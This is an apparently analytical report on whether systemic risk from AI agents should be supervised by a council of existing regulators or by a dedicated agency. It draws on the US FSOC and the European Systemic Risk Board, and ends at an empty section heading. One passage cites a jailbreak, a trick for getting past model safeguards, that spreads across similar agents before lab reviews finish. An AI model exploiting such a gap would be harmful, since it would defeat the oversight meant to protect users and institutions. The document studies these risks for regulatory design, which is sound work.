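# A council of existing regulators or a dedicated agency: what form a systemic AI supervisor should take

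## What is a systemic AI supervisor, and what forms could it take?

A systemic AI supervisor is a public body meant to find and reduce systemic risk among AI agents and the firms that build and use them. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads from one firm or system to many others, making the whole less safe than its parts appear when examined separately. The idea comes from banking, where governments set up such bodies after the 2008 financial crisis. Legislatures now face the questions of whether AI needs one and whether existing regulators should run it together or hand the job to a new agency.

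An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or changing software, with little or no human approval of each step. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, describes how the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, calls on software tools or other AI systems, and makes the payment or sends the order itself. It is still unclear how much firms will let agents do on their own. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expected agents in finance to remain supervised assistants in the near term. Two months later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said it was unrealistic to rely on a human checking every action an agent takes, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

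### Why agents in different firms can fail together

Few firms train their own models. Most rent or adapt models from a handful of developers, so a bank's payments agent and a hospital's scheduling agent may run on the same model without either institution knowing.

Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent built on the same model, and each agent has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on any given day. If the faults are independent, about ten agents misfire each day. If every fault comes from the shared model, all 1,000 misfire on the same day, about once every hundred days. An inspector who visits a single firm would measure the same 1% rate in both cases, and so could not tell which one applied.

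Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this. Both work for the Federal Reserve, but the views are their own. When a population of agents shares a model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents does not lower. They also find that agents that defer to one another more under stress can start to move together even if they share no model. Their input figures are illustrative, so the proofs show that such a floor can exist but not how high it is in any real market.

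Buying AI models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions with known outcomes, although some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data.

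A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how this affects people outside the firms. Each firm ranks the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants deserved to be rejected everywhere, since all the firms were filling the same job and a poor match for one was a poor match for all. Still, no employer could have spotted the pattern from its own records, which would show only that it had turned away three quarters of its applicants, as it intended.

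Agents can also stop working at the same time because they depend on the same infrastructure. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all suffered outages within hours of each other. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. Public information at the time neither confirmed nor ruled out a common cause. A bank regulator looking into a resulting outage at its own banks would have had no obvious way to find out whether there was one.

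### Supervising firms and supervising systems

Financial regulators distinguish between microprudential supervision, which aims to keep a single firm safe, and macroprudential supervision, which aims to keep the whole system safe. A microprudential supervisor checks whether a bank holds enough capital and has tested the models it relies on. A macroprudential supervisor asks what would happen if every bank sold the same asset at once. The two aims can conflict. Selling risky assets in a falling market makes one bank safer, but if every bank does it, the price collapses and they are all worse off.

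Microprudential and macroprudential regulation also use different tools. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) classes capital requirements, stress tests and disclosure as microprudential. The macroprudential tools are buffers that rise in booms, stricter rules for institutions whose failure would hurt everyone, and "living wills" that plan an orderly closure in advance. Mehta considers nearly all current AI safety practice microprudential because it tests one model or reviews one release at a time. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) that this approach misses. It is found in one laboratory's agent and works on similar agents elsewhere before any laboratory has finished its internal review.

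Governments learned from the 2008 financial crisis that they needed to supervise the financial system as a whole. Before then, each regulator watched the firms in its own remit, and risk built up between those remits. The insurer American International Group sold protection against losses on mortgage securities through a unit that state insurance regulators did not oversee, and the federal agency that oversaw the parent company specialised in savings banks. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to rescue the group. To make someone responsible for looking across remits, the United States and the European Union each created a systemic body in 2010, and Britain gave one statutory powers in 2013.

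AI agents create similar gaps. Reed and colleagues describe an EU bank that uses AI to score borrowers. The bank is subject to data protection law, the EU's AI Act, securities and consumer-credit rules, equality law and its national financial regulator, and these regimes set incompatible tests for the same system. Even with so many supervisors, the bank's financial regulator cannot see what the same model is doing in a hospital.

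### Three forms of supervisor

A council is made up of the heads of existing regulators and acts mainly through its members' powers. The main examples are the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), though central bank governors make up much of the ESRB. A committee with a power of direction has legal authority to order a regulator to use its powers in a specified way, as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) can. A dedicated agency is created to regulate AI and has its own staff and legal powers. It can be independent or part of a government department.

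| Form | Who sits on it? | Whom can it bind? | Who carries out its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Heads of existing regulators | Few or none; it mostly warns and recommends | The member regulators, if they agree |
| Committee with a power of direction | A standing group of officials and outside experts | The regulators that its statute names, on the matters that the statute lists | Those regulators, whether or not they agree |
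| Dedicated agency | Its own head or commissioners | The firms inside its regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary of its power | Its own staff |

Suppose each body learned that two thirds of a country's payment firms run their agents on the same model. The council would recommend that the payments regulator require firms to keep a second model ready, but the regulator could decline. The committee could order the regulator to impose that requirement, provided the law lists the measure among the committee's powers. The agency could deal directly with the payment firms or the model's developer, provided the law gives it authority over them. If its authority covers only developers, the agency could demand changes to the model but, like the council, would have to ask the payments regulator to require a backup.

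Real bodies therefore fall at different points on a scale. The FSOC is more than a discussion group because it can formally designate a firm as systemically important, which places the firm under stricter rules. The FPC can direct regulators only on set matters. Otherwise it makes recommendations, and the regulator must comply or explain why it has not. Bills before the US Congress in 2026 would create agencies within a government department, with a politician above them. The forms can also be combined, since an AI agency could sit on a council or take directions from a committee.

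### Four tests

The comparison between these forms turns on binding authority, speed, expertise and turf conflicts.

Binding authority is the power to make someone act. A body does well on this criterion if it can compel whichever firm or regulator can fix a fault to fix it. Nagaraj and Lee give a reason to weigh the criterion heavily. In their model, the risk of irreversible, system-wide harm can be lowered only by measures taken beforehand, such as limits on how many firms depend on one model, and not by monitoring agents and intervening afterwards. This result assumes that no review catches an irreversible action in time. Where a payment system holds large transfers for an hour, for example, monitoring is more useful than the theorem implies.

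A body is fast enough if it can act before a fault has finished spreading, which may mean hours for a failure in progress and months for a slow build-up of dependence. Financial bodies developed around credit cycles that last years, whereas Mehta points out that AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters.

A body does well on expertise if its own staff can check what a developer tells them about a model. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can meet this standard. They suspect that the staff of the big AI providers have most of the knowledge needed to spot systemic risk, and suggest that the law might require those providers to do the analysis. Microsoft funded their project, which is a reason to examine that proposal closely, but the shortage of expertise they describe is plausible.

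Turf conflicts are disputes between public bodies over who is in charge. A supervisor handles them well if every firm knows whose order prevails and two authorities don't leave a risk unwatched because each expects the other to handle it.

### How far the comparison with finance goes

The comparison is sound in two respects. Correlated exposure is the same problem whether everyone holds the same mortgage bond or relies on the same language model, and in both cases there are gaps between regulators. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that AI agents are deepening the connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

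Measurement is a weaker point, because there is no agreed measure of AI systemic risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes an "AI Monoculture Index", the product of three estimated quantities. Mehta instead proposes multiplying a model's training compute, autonomy and reach. Neither measure is as well established as a bank's capital ratio, and both face a more basic problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement found between models depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree 68% of the time. But if the same fifth of the questions is too hard for every model, the two will agree on every question without sharing a flaw. A supervisor that wanted to order firms to diversify would have to defend its choice of baseline, probably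 in court.

When buffers fail in finance, a central bank can inject money into the system, but Mehta sees no equivalent for a misbehaving AI system that has already spread. Ordinary capital buffers do not carry over to AI either. Nagaraj and Lee explain that bank capital works because the reserve and the loss are both in money, and a later inflow can make up the loss. A reserve cannot undo the publication of a million medical records. AI supervision therefore depends more on prevention, and on whoever has the authority to impose it.

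Reed and colleagues also object that existing macroprudential instruments were designed for human failure. Agents trained on overlapping data and similar models can converge on one strategy without any contact between firms, which leads to faster and stronger herding than among humans. The instruments' designers also did not have in mind failures that emerge from interactions between agents. Reed and colleagues say this is why the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has asked for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. The Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks would do, but Breeden conceded much of the objection in June, according to Seers's report: "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

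The argument is right about speed but overstates the contrast. Reed and colleagues write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional, but bank runs are a counterexample. A capital buffer also absorbs a trading loss whether a person or an AI agent made the trade. The objection is strongest for the tools that councils use most, which work through a person's judgment, such as a public warning or a letter to a board. An agent may have acted many times before anyone reads the letter.

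The last difference most directly affects the choice of form. Every large bank has a regulator, so a financial council or committee can always direct that regulator or make recommendations to it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly have no sectoral regulator. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Elsewhere, as Reed and colleagues observe, most regulation applies to the user of the AI, who often cannot see or fix a fault that began further up the supply chain. A council drawn only from existing regulators would include those responsible for banks, hospitals and telephone companies, but in most countries no member would have authority over the developer whose model all those institutions use.

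## How does the US council of financial regulators work, and what has it done?

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis. Some reformers had wanted a dedicated regulator for systemic risk, but the council has more limited powers. It cannot impose requirements on a firm, a market or a product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The council can monitor risks, bring regulators together, make recommendations and designate firms. The Federal Reserve or another member agency, not the council, then oversees the designated firms.

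### Who sits on the council and who votes

The council has ten voting members and five nonvoting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it and has one vote. Eight more votes belong to the heads of the federal agencies that regulate banks (three agencies), credit unions, securities, derivatives, housing finance and consumer finance. The tenth belongs to an independent insurance expert appointed by the president, because states regulate insurers and there is no federal insurance regulator. The nonvoting members are the directors of two Treasury offices, one for financial research and one for insurance, and a state regulator each for insurance, banking and securities. The council may look at risks that begin outside finance, but none of its members regulates anything outside it.

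The council must meet at least once a quarter, and either the chair or a majority of members can call a meeting. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council and in practice sets the agenda, so priorities change with the Secretary. Under Janet Yellen, the council published a report on climate risk in 2021. At a September 2025 meeting under Scott Bessent, staff presented new priorities and discussed the importance of economic growth, according to Treasury's *READOUT* (2025).

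Several member agencies are led by a board or commission, and some of these must include members of both parties. But the Dodd-Frank Act gives each agency's council seat to its head, who has sole discretion over the vote, so a vote on the council does not commit the agency. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can back a measure on the council that most of the SEC's own commissioners oppose, as happened over money market funds in 2012. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have seated every commissioner while keeping one vote per agency, but it never became law.

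### How a risk becomes a recommendation

Take the earlier example of a country where two thirds of payment firms run their agents on the same model. In the United States, the staff of the council and its member agencies would probably be the first to notice, because they do most of the monitoring. They would then assess whether the risk deserved action. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a proposal to revise the council's guidance, lists four questions for this stage:

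1. What could trigger the risk, and which weaknesses would it exploit?
2. How would the harm reach markets and firms?
3. How large would the effect on the financial system be?
4. Could it do significant damage to the wider economy?

These questions apply well to the shared model. Under the proposal, it is a weakness when a few providers supply an important service that nobody could quickly replace. The concern is greater if those providers are exposed to the same risks and so are likely to come under stress together. The council could therefore recognise the problem of correlated agents without a new theory.

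The council would have more trouble acting on the problem. Members would first talk to the responsible regulator, usually in private, and if that regulator required firms to keep a backup model, the matter could end there. Otherwise the council could put a recommendation in its annual report or use the formal procedure in section 120 of the Act. In that procedure, it consults the regulator, publishes a draft for public comment and then recommends stricter standards for the activity, which the regulator can decline to adopt.

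Where no regulator has authority over a financial activity, the council can ask Congress for a new law. No member regulates the developer of the shared model, so requiring the developer to fix a problem in it would probably take legislation too. But the Congressional Research Service found that the council has rarely made recommendations to Congress, and that Congress has acted on none of them.

### How the council designates a firm

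Designation is the council's strongest regular power. It applies to nonbank financial companies, such as insurers, investment firms and nonbank lenders. The company must be mainly engaged in finance, so the power would be hard to use on an AI developer. The council must also find that the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability.

A review has two stages. The council tells the company it is under review and makes a preliminary assessment from public information and regulators' files. If members vote to go further, the Treasury's research office collects confidential data from the company for a deeper study. The council can then propose a designation, and the company can ask for a hearing before the final vote. The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company and writes the stricter rules it must follow. The company has 30 days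 to challenge the designation in court, where a judge decides only whether it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the council did not reason properly from the evidence. The council must reconsider every designation at least once a year.

A final designation needs two thirds of the voting members then serving, and the chair must be one of them. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes. As an illustration, suppose each member independently supports a designation with probability 0.7. The chair agrees 70% of the time, and at least six of the other nine agree about 73% of the time. Multiplying the two gives:

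P(designation) = 0.7 × 0.73 ≈ 0.51

So a proposal that each member is quite likely to support passes only about half the time. If any seven votes were enough, it would pass 65% of the time. The chair's veto accounts for the difference of 14 percentage points.

In practice, members do not decide independently. They read the same staff analysis and try to persuade each other, and the same president appointed many of them. If the other nine always voted with the chair, the chance of designation would be the chair's own 70%, or zero if the chair opposed designation on principle. The more closely members' views move together, the less the two-thirds rule matters and the more the outcome depends on who runs the Treasury.

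### What the council has done with its powers

The council has designated four nonbank companies in its history. All four were free of the label by the end of 2018.

| Company | Business | Designated | Released | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American International Group | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote |
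| Prudential Financial | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

None of the four ever had to follow the stricter rules that designation was supposed to bring. The Federal Reserve proposed such rules for nonbanks but never finished them, partly because it struggled to adapt requirements designed for banks to companies with a different business. If a bill promises to designate "systemically important" AI systems, the designation will likewise be only as useful as the rules that follow, and someone will need to know how to write them.

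Designation may still have had an effect. Before GE Capital was released from designation, it sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%. Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the council during the first Trump administration, argued that designation had encouraged all the companies to reduce their risks. This is believable for GE Capital, though the company had other reasons to shrink and the figures don't show how much designation contributed. It is harder to believe for Prudential, whose total assets grew while it was designated. When the council explained why it released Prudential, it conceded that parts of the company's business had not changed materially. It redacted much of the rest of the explanation, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

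No public record shows the council starting a designation since 2014. The Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations: no remaining nonbank is dangerous enough, members do not think designation reduces risk, or the power proved politically impossible to use. The first is doubtful because the largest nonbanks have generally grown since 2018. The Service focuses mostly on the third. The council had designated only four companies, three of them insurers, so each could complain that the council had singled it out from its competitors.

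The committee that handles designations has been inactive too. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the work of a group of inspectors general who oversee financial agencies, found that the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. The council replied that the committee had nothing to do because no company had been selected for designation, and that two other committees were watching for threats. The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the charter. The explanation is reasonable for a committee that processes cases, but it also means that the group charged with considering designations never met to discuss whether any company should be designated.

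The council has had the most success with market utilities, the systems that process payments and settle trades. It designated eight of them in 2012, and all eight are still on the list. Most did not contest the designation because they kept their existing regulators, the new requirements resembled the old ones, and they gained access to accounts and emergency lending at the Federal Reserve. The insurers, by contrast, had faced a new federal supervisor with unfinished rules.

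The law on utilities also gives the council something close to a power to direct other regulators. If the Federal Reserve considers the risk standards of the SEC or the derivatives regulator too weak for a utility, it can ask the council to step in. The council can then, by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, require the regulator to impose standards the council has written. A simple majority of the council can also order enforcement action. So Congress let the council bind regulators, but only for a short list of institutions whose failure would stop the payments system.

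The council has rarely used its other formal powers. It has used section 120 once in 15 years, for the money market funds in 2012, and the SEC later adopted reforms. It can suspend or cancel a rule of the consumer finance regulator by a two-thirds vote, but it has never held one. Its members have also never approved the emergency measures in the Act, which would let the Federal Reserve cap a large firm's borrowing or, as a last resort, make a large bank sell assets. The emergency measures may have gone unused because no emergency required them. The single use of section 120 is more telling, because Congress meant that procedure for ordinary times.

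### The MetLife case

MetLife, one of the largest US life insurers, was the only company to get its designation overturned in court. On March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation. She agreed with the council that MetLife did enough financial business to be eligible. However, she found "fundamental violations of administrative law" in how the council had reached its decision, the law firm Simpson Thacher reported in *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016).

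One violation was that the council considered what would happen if MetLife got into serious trouble but did not assess how vulnerable MetLife was to such trouble, as its own 2012 guidance had indicated it would. An agency may change its approach if it explains why, but the council denied having done so. "FSOC insists that it changed nothing. But clearly it did so," the judge wrote, in a passage quoted by American Banker's *Damning ruling against FSOC could cripple council*. She also found that the council had changed its view of what counts as a threat to financial stability.

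The other violation was that the council had ignored what designation would cost MetLife, and this part of the ruling is more debatable. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, objected that the council could not have estimated the cost, because the Federal Reserve decides which rules apply only after the designation. It also argued that the judge had substituted her own judgment for the council's, although courts are supposed to defer under the Act. The point about timing is strong, and the council concedes it in its 2026 proposal, writing that the new requirements "will not be known to the Council during its analysis". For companies that behave like banks, the council suggests using the cost of the rules for large banks as a stand-in. There is no such stand-in for an insurer or an asset manager, and there would be none for a new kind of firm.

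The government appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments in October 2016. The case was then put on hold while the Treasury reviewed the designation process on the new president's instructions (Regulation Tomorrow, *MetLife SIFI lawsuit dismissed FSOC designation process may change*). In January 2018, after that review, the council and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. Mnuchin said that a majority of the council's voting members had recommended the settlement (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Regulator Pulls Back from MetLife's 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Designation*, 2018). MetLife (2018) announced that it had agreed to support a request that the judge withdraw the part of her opinion on costs. The rest of the opinion was to stand.

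No higher court therefore ever decided whether the judge was right. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may make future designations harder to defend. A supervisor that wanted to designate an AI model on similar legal terms should expect that it too would have to estimate how likely a failure is and account for what the designation will cost. The likelihood of failure would be harder to estimate for AI agents, which have been in wide use for a few years at most, than for insurers and banks, which have a long history of failures.

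### How the guidance has swung back and forth

The Act says little about how the council should choose companies, so the council has filled in the details through guidance. It has rewritten that guidance after each change of party in the White House since 2017.

The first version, issued in 2012 under President Obama, focused on individual companies. Staff would narrow a broad group of companies using six simple numerical measures, consult the regulators of the remaining companies, and then study a few in depth.

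In 2019, under President Trump, the council reversed its policy. It would first try to deal with a risky activity through the regulators of all the firms engaged in it, and would designate a company only if that failed. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely a company was to get into distress, as the judge in the MetLife case had required, and to tell the company how it could escape designation. A fair argument for starting with activities is that if ten firms do the same risky thing, designating one of them pushes business to the other nine. But the approach depends on regulators adopting the rules the council suggests, and the Congressional Research Service found that they have adopted almost no such rules since 2019.

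In November 2023, the council under President Biden dropped the requirements to try activity-based regulation, calculate costs and benefits, and estimate the likelihood of distress before designating a company. This made designation easier in principle, but the council did not designate any companies.

The second Trump administration is trying to restore the 2019 approach. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had asked for the 2023 guidance to be withdrawn, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. On March 25, 2026, the council proposed a replacement. The law firm Debevoise, in *Back to the Future* (2026), concluded that it would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The council would again address risky activities before considering individual companies, and would again weigh costs against benefits and assess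 how likely a company is to fall into distress. To be designated, a company would have to threaten "severe damage" to the broader economy, a higher bar than in 2023. After a preliminary review, the council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days.

The proposal would also treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible source of financial instability, so the council could examine a regulation as a risk. The council could write to a member agency about a risk and ask it to reply in writing, by a set deadline, with what it intends to do. This resembles "comply or explain", although guidance cannot legally oblige an agency to answer. The council admits that trying an activities-based approach first and analysing costs could delay its response to a threat that designation would handle better.

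Comments on the proposal closed on May 14, 2026, and in July staff briefed the council on them while members were still working toward a final text. Treasury's account of the September 29 meeting, carried by Newsroom America as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance, so the 2023 version remained in place and the proposal was still pending.

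The council approved the 2019 guidance unanimously, according to regreport.info's *Guidance 'transforms' non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). JD Supra reports that it was unanimous again in 2023, when it undid much of that work, and CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) records another unanimous vote for the proposal to restore it. If ten members voted independently and each agreed with probability 0.7, they would all agree only about 3% of the time. Chairs seldom call a vote they expect to lose, which explains some of the unanimity. Even so, three unanimous votes in alternating directions seem to reflect changes in the council's membership more than members changing their minds.

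### The council's work on AI

The council named AI as a vulnerability in the financial system in its 2023 annual report. Under Bessent, it has worked on AI mainly through discussions. On December 11, 2025, he announced a series of roundtables with financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and outside specialists. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes the aim as finding the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them "while preserving safety and soundness". The topics were strategy and governance, creating value with AI, cybersecurity and risk management, and the implications for financial stability. The series began on March 4, 2026, and ended in June.

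The council also has an AI working group. Its staff presented their work at the July 15 meeting, according to Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and members were also briefed on the four roundtables and the effects of AI on jobs and capital markets. The readout does not mention any recommendation to a regulator, proposed rule or published finding on AI, and Treasury's account of the September meeting has no separate item on the working group.

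This is a thin result for nine months of work, though not an unusual one. The council often works through private conversations between regulators, and the roundtables may have changed what some of them ask of banks. Its 2026 annual report, which staff were planning in July, could contain recommendations on AI. These would probably be modest, since most recommendations in past reports told agencies to keep monitoring an issue or continue what they were already doing.

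The purpose of the series may matter more than its output. Three of its four topics were about how a financial institution can use AI well or safely, and the safety part is a microprudential concern. Only the last topic was directly about the financial system as a whole.

### A badly designed regulator or a working coordinator?

Paolo Saguato, a law professor at George Mason University, believes that the council's troubles come from its design. His *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2022) divides its history into stages that follow the political calendar: full engagement in Obama's first term, a second term with a divided Congress, a reassessment under Trump and a revival under Biden. Because the Treasury Secretary leads the council, each election can change how hard it works and on what. Saguato calls this an "architectural vulnerability" and concludes that a body meant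 to guard against systemic risk functions only intermittently. This also limits the Federal Reserve, which can act as a regulator of last resort for a nonbank only when the council has designated that firm.

The events since 2022 fit this account well. The guidance has moved back towards its 2019 form, economic growth has replaced climate as a priority, and staffing has followed the same cycle. Saguato also notes another reading, that Congress deliberately made the council a political body that would respond to elections. The swings would then be legitimate but could still do harm, because systemic risk builds up over several years, often longer than one Treasury Secretary stays in office.

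Defenders of the council can reply that critics are judging it by the wrong standard. Congress gave it the job of getting regulators to talk to each other and look beyond their own industries. On this view, the fact that it has made few designations and formal recommendations proves little, because a good coordinator settles matters before they reach a vote. In its 2020 review of the mortgage market, for example, the council informally backed capital requirements for the government-sponsored mortgage companies, and their regulator adopted them. Existing regulators also usually know more about their firms than the council does. And the Treasury Secretary could use a stronger council to impose the administration's agenda on agencies that Congress made independent.

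This defence explains why the council has issued so few orders, and private coordination does leave little trace. It answers Saguato less well, because a coordinator also needs a steady agenda, and the council's agenda still depends on its chair. If quiet coordination were working well, it should also have produced more rules on risky activities, especially after 2019, when the council made such rules its preferred method.

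Saguato proposes two remedies, drawing on British and European experience. Congress could make the chair of the Federal Reserve a co-chair of the council with the Treasury Secretary, or create a new systemic risk council inside the Federal Reserve. Other scholars have gone further. Hilary Allen, for example, argued in 2015 for a standalone financial stability regulator. A co-chair would probably make the council's priorities more stable from one administration to the next. But unless Congress also changed section 120, the SEC and the other members could still ignore the council's recommendations.

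## What can the European Systemic Risk Board achieve without binding powers?

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work in January 2011, watches for systemic risk across the European Union's financial system. It has fewer powers than the US council (FSOC): it cannot designate a firm, and no regulator has to obey it. Yet it has used its powers far more. By the end of 2024 it had issued 30 recommendations on its own initiative, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a High-Level Group of four of its own senior figures. FSOC had used its formal procedure for recommending stricter standards only once. The group also found that almost all recipients of ESRB recommendations had followed them or given a good reason for not doing so. Whether a council for AI agents should copy this model depends on what the ESRB recommended and who judged the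 results.

### Who sits on the board

The General Board makes the ESRB's decisions. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the law that created the ESRB, gives each voting member one vote.

| Voting members | Votes |
|---|---|
| Governors of the national central banks, or another national authority that leads on financial stability | 27 |
| President and vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB) | 2 |
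| Heads of the three EU authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets | 3 |
| European Commission | 1 |
| Chair and two vice-chairs of the scientific advisory committee | 3 |
| Chair of the technical advisory committee | 1 |

National supervisors attend without a vote, as do the head of the ECB's banking supervision and the head of the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The president of the ECB chairs the meetings and can break ties but has no veto. No member may work in the financial industry or hold a post in a national government. The ESRB's priorities therefore depend much less on elections than FSOC's do.

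Central bankers hold up to 29 of the board's 37 votes, which affects what it looks at. Some of those consulted for the European Commission's report *on the mission and organisation of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)* (2014) saw a "banking bias", which they attributed partly to secretariat staff who came from central banks. The Commission replied that banks are usually the main source of systemic risk, a reasonable defence for a financial body. A council for AI agents would have less excuse for such a bias if one industry's regulators held most of its votes.

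A small secretariat in Frankfurt runs the daily work, and the ECB provides it with analysis, money and administrative help. The board also gains some of the ECB's reputation from this arrangement, which matters because it can only persuade. The technical committee, made up of staff from the member institutions, does much of the analysis. The scientific committee has 15 outside experts, most of them academics.

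Nearly everyone the Commission consulted thought the General Board, with 67 members at the time, was too large. They worried that it could not easily discuss confidential matters or reach decisions. Ten years later it had 78 member institutions, even though Britain had left.

### Warnings and recommendations

A warning identifies a serious risk, while a recommendation asks particular authorities to act on one and must include a timetable. A simple majority can issue a confidential warning, but adopting a recommendation or publishing either document takes two thirds of the votes cast. If all 37 members vote, 25 must be in favour, so 13 can block adoption or publication.

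The board had issued four warnings by the end of 2024. In three of them, issued in 2016, 2019 and 2021, it told a total of 18 countries that their housing markets were vulnerable. The fourth, in September 2022, was a general warning about the financial system after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The housing warnings are the best evidence that the board can influence policy, because limits on mortgage lending are seldom popular. All 18 countries tightened their rules, mostly by making banks hold more capital or by restricting what households could borrow. The board later judged the measures sufficient in eight countries and inadequate in ten. It then sent recommendations to eight of those ten and decided to reassess the remaining two, Bulgaria and Croatia, in early 2025. Some of the 18 might have acted without a warning, since their own authorities were watching the same markets, but the warnings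 seem to have prompted most of them to act, even if fewer than half did enough.

In July 2026 the ESRB published a report on the risks that the most capable AI models pose to finance, as did the Bank of England, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). On December 4 it raised the alarm about financial stability again, listing cyberattacks and AI among the dangers, the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported in *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026). Neither a report nor a warning obliges anyone to respond, since only a recommendation starts the "act or explain" procedure.

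### How "act or explain" works

Suppose again that two thirds of payment firms run their agents on the same model, this time across the EU. The board would first need to discover this, and it can ask the EU financial authorities for data, normally in a form that doesn't identify individual firms. If it wants to know which firm uses which model, it must explain why that information matters for the whole system, and the authority it asks can send the request back for more justification.

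The authorities have always supplied the data in the end, but the ESRB's High-Level Group called the process "cumbersome and slow". During the market turmoil of March 2020 and the banking troubles of March 2023, the board lacked immediate access to the balance sheets of banks and insurers and could not work out how their risks interacted. The group wanted automatic access. An amendment to the Regulation in October 2025 set rules for sharing data that authorities already hold, but the board must still justify its requests for firm-level data. It must report on the remaining legal obstacles by November 2027.

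Once it had the evidence, the board could address a recommendation to any of these:

- the EU as a whole or individual member states
- the three EU financial authorities
- national supervisors and national macroprudential authorities
- the ECB in its role as a bank supervisor
- the authorities that deal with failing banks
- the Commission, on EU legislation

The European Systemic Risk Board could recommend that national supervisors require the payment firms to keep a second model ready, and that the Commission propose a law covering the model's developer. It could not address recommendations to the firms or the developer directly.

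Article 17 of the Regulation then requires each authority to tell the European Parliament, the member governments (meeting as the Council of the EU), the Commission and the ESRB what it has done, and to justify any inaction. Britain's "comply or explain" works on the same principle.

A team drawn mostly from the member authorities then grades the replies. At least two people assess each reply, and nobody grades their own national authority. The team scores each element of the recommendation, weights the scores by importance and adds them up.

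| Grade for one element | Score |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 0.75 |
| Partially compliant | 0.5 |
| Materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Non-compliant | 0 |
| No action, sufficiently explained | 1 |
| No action, insufficiently explained | 0 |

A total score of at least 0.90 is graded "fully compliant" overall, and one between 0.67 and 0.90 is graded "largely compliant". An authority that does nothing but justifies its inaction well therefore scores higher than one that does most of what the board asked. This makes sense if the risk does not exist in that authority's country, but it also means that a high score does not measure how much the authority changed.

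If the board decides that an authority has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it informs that authority, the Parliament, the member governments and the relevant EU financial authorities, under confidentiality rules. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can invite the board's chair to present the finding, and the authority can ask to take part in the discussion. The procedure then ends without a fine or an order.

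The board's main sanction is therefore public embarrassment. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page says that the board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, and that publication can encourage compliance. An authority that receives a public recommendation has the right to publish a reply. The board can also confidentially warn member governments of an emergency. The governments then decide whether to declare one, which would give the EU financial authorities stronger powers.

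### The cyber recommendation from start to finish

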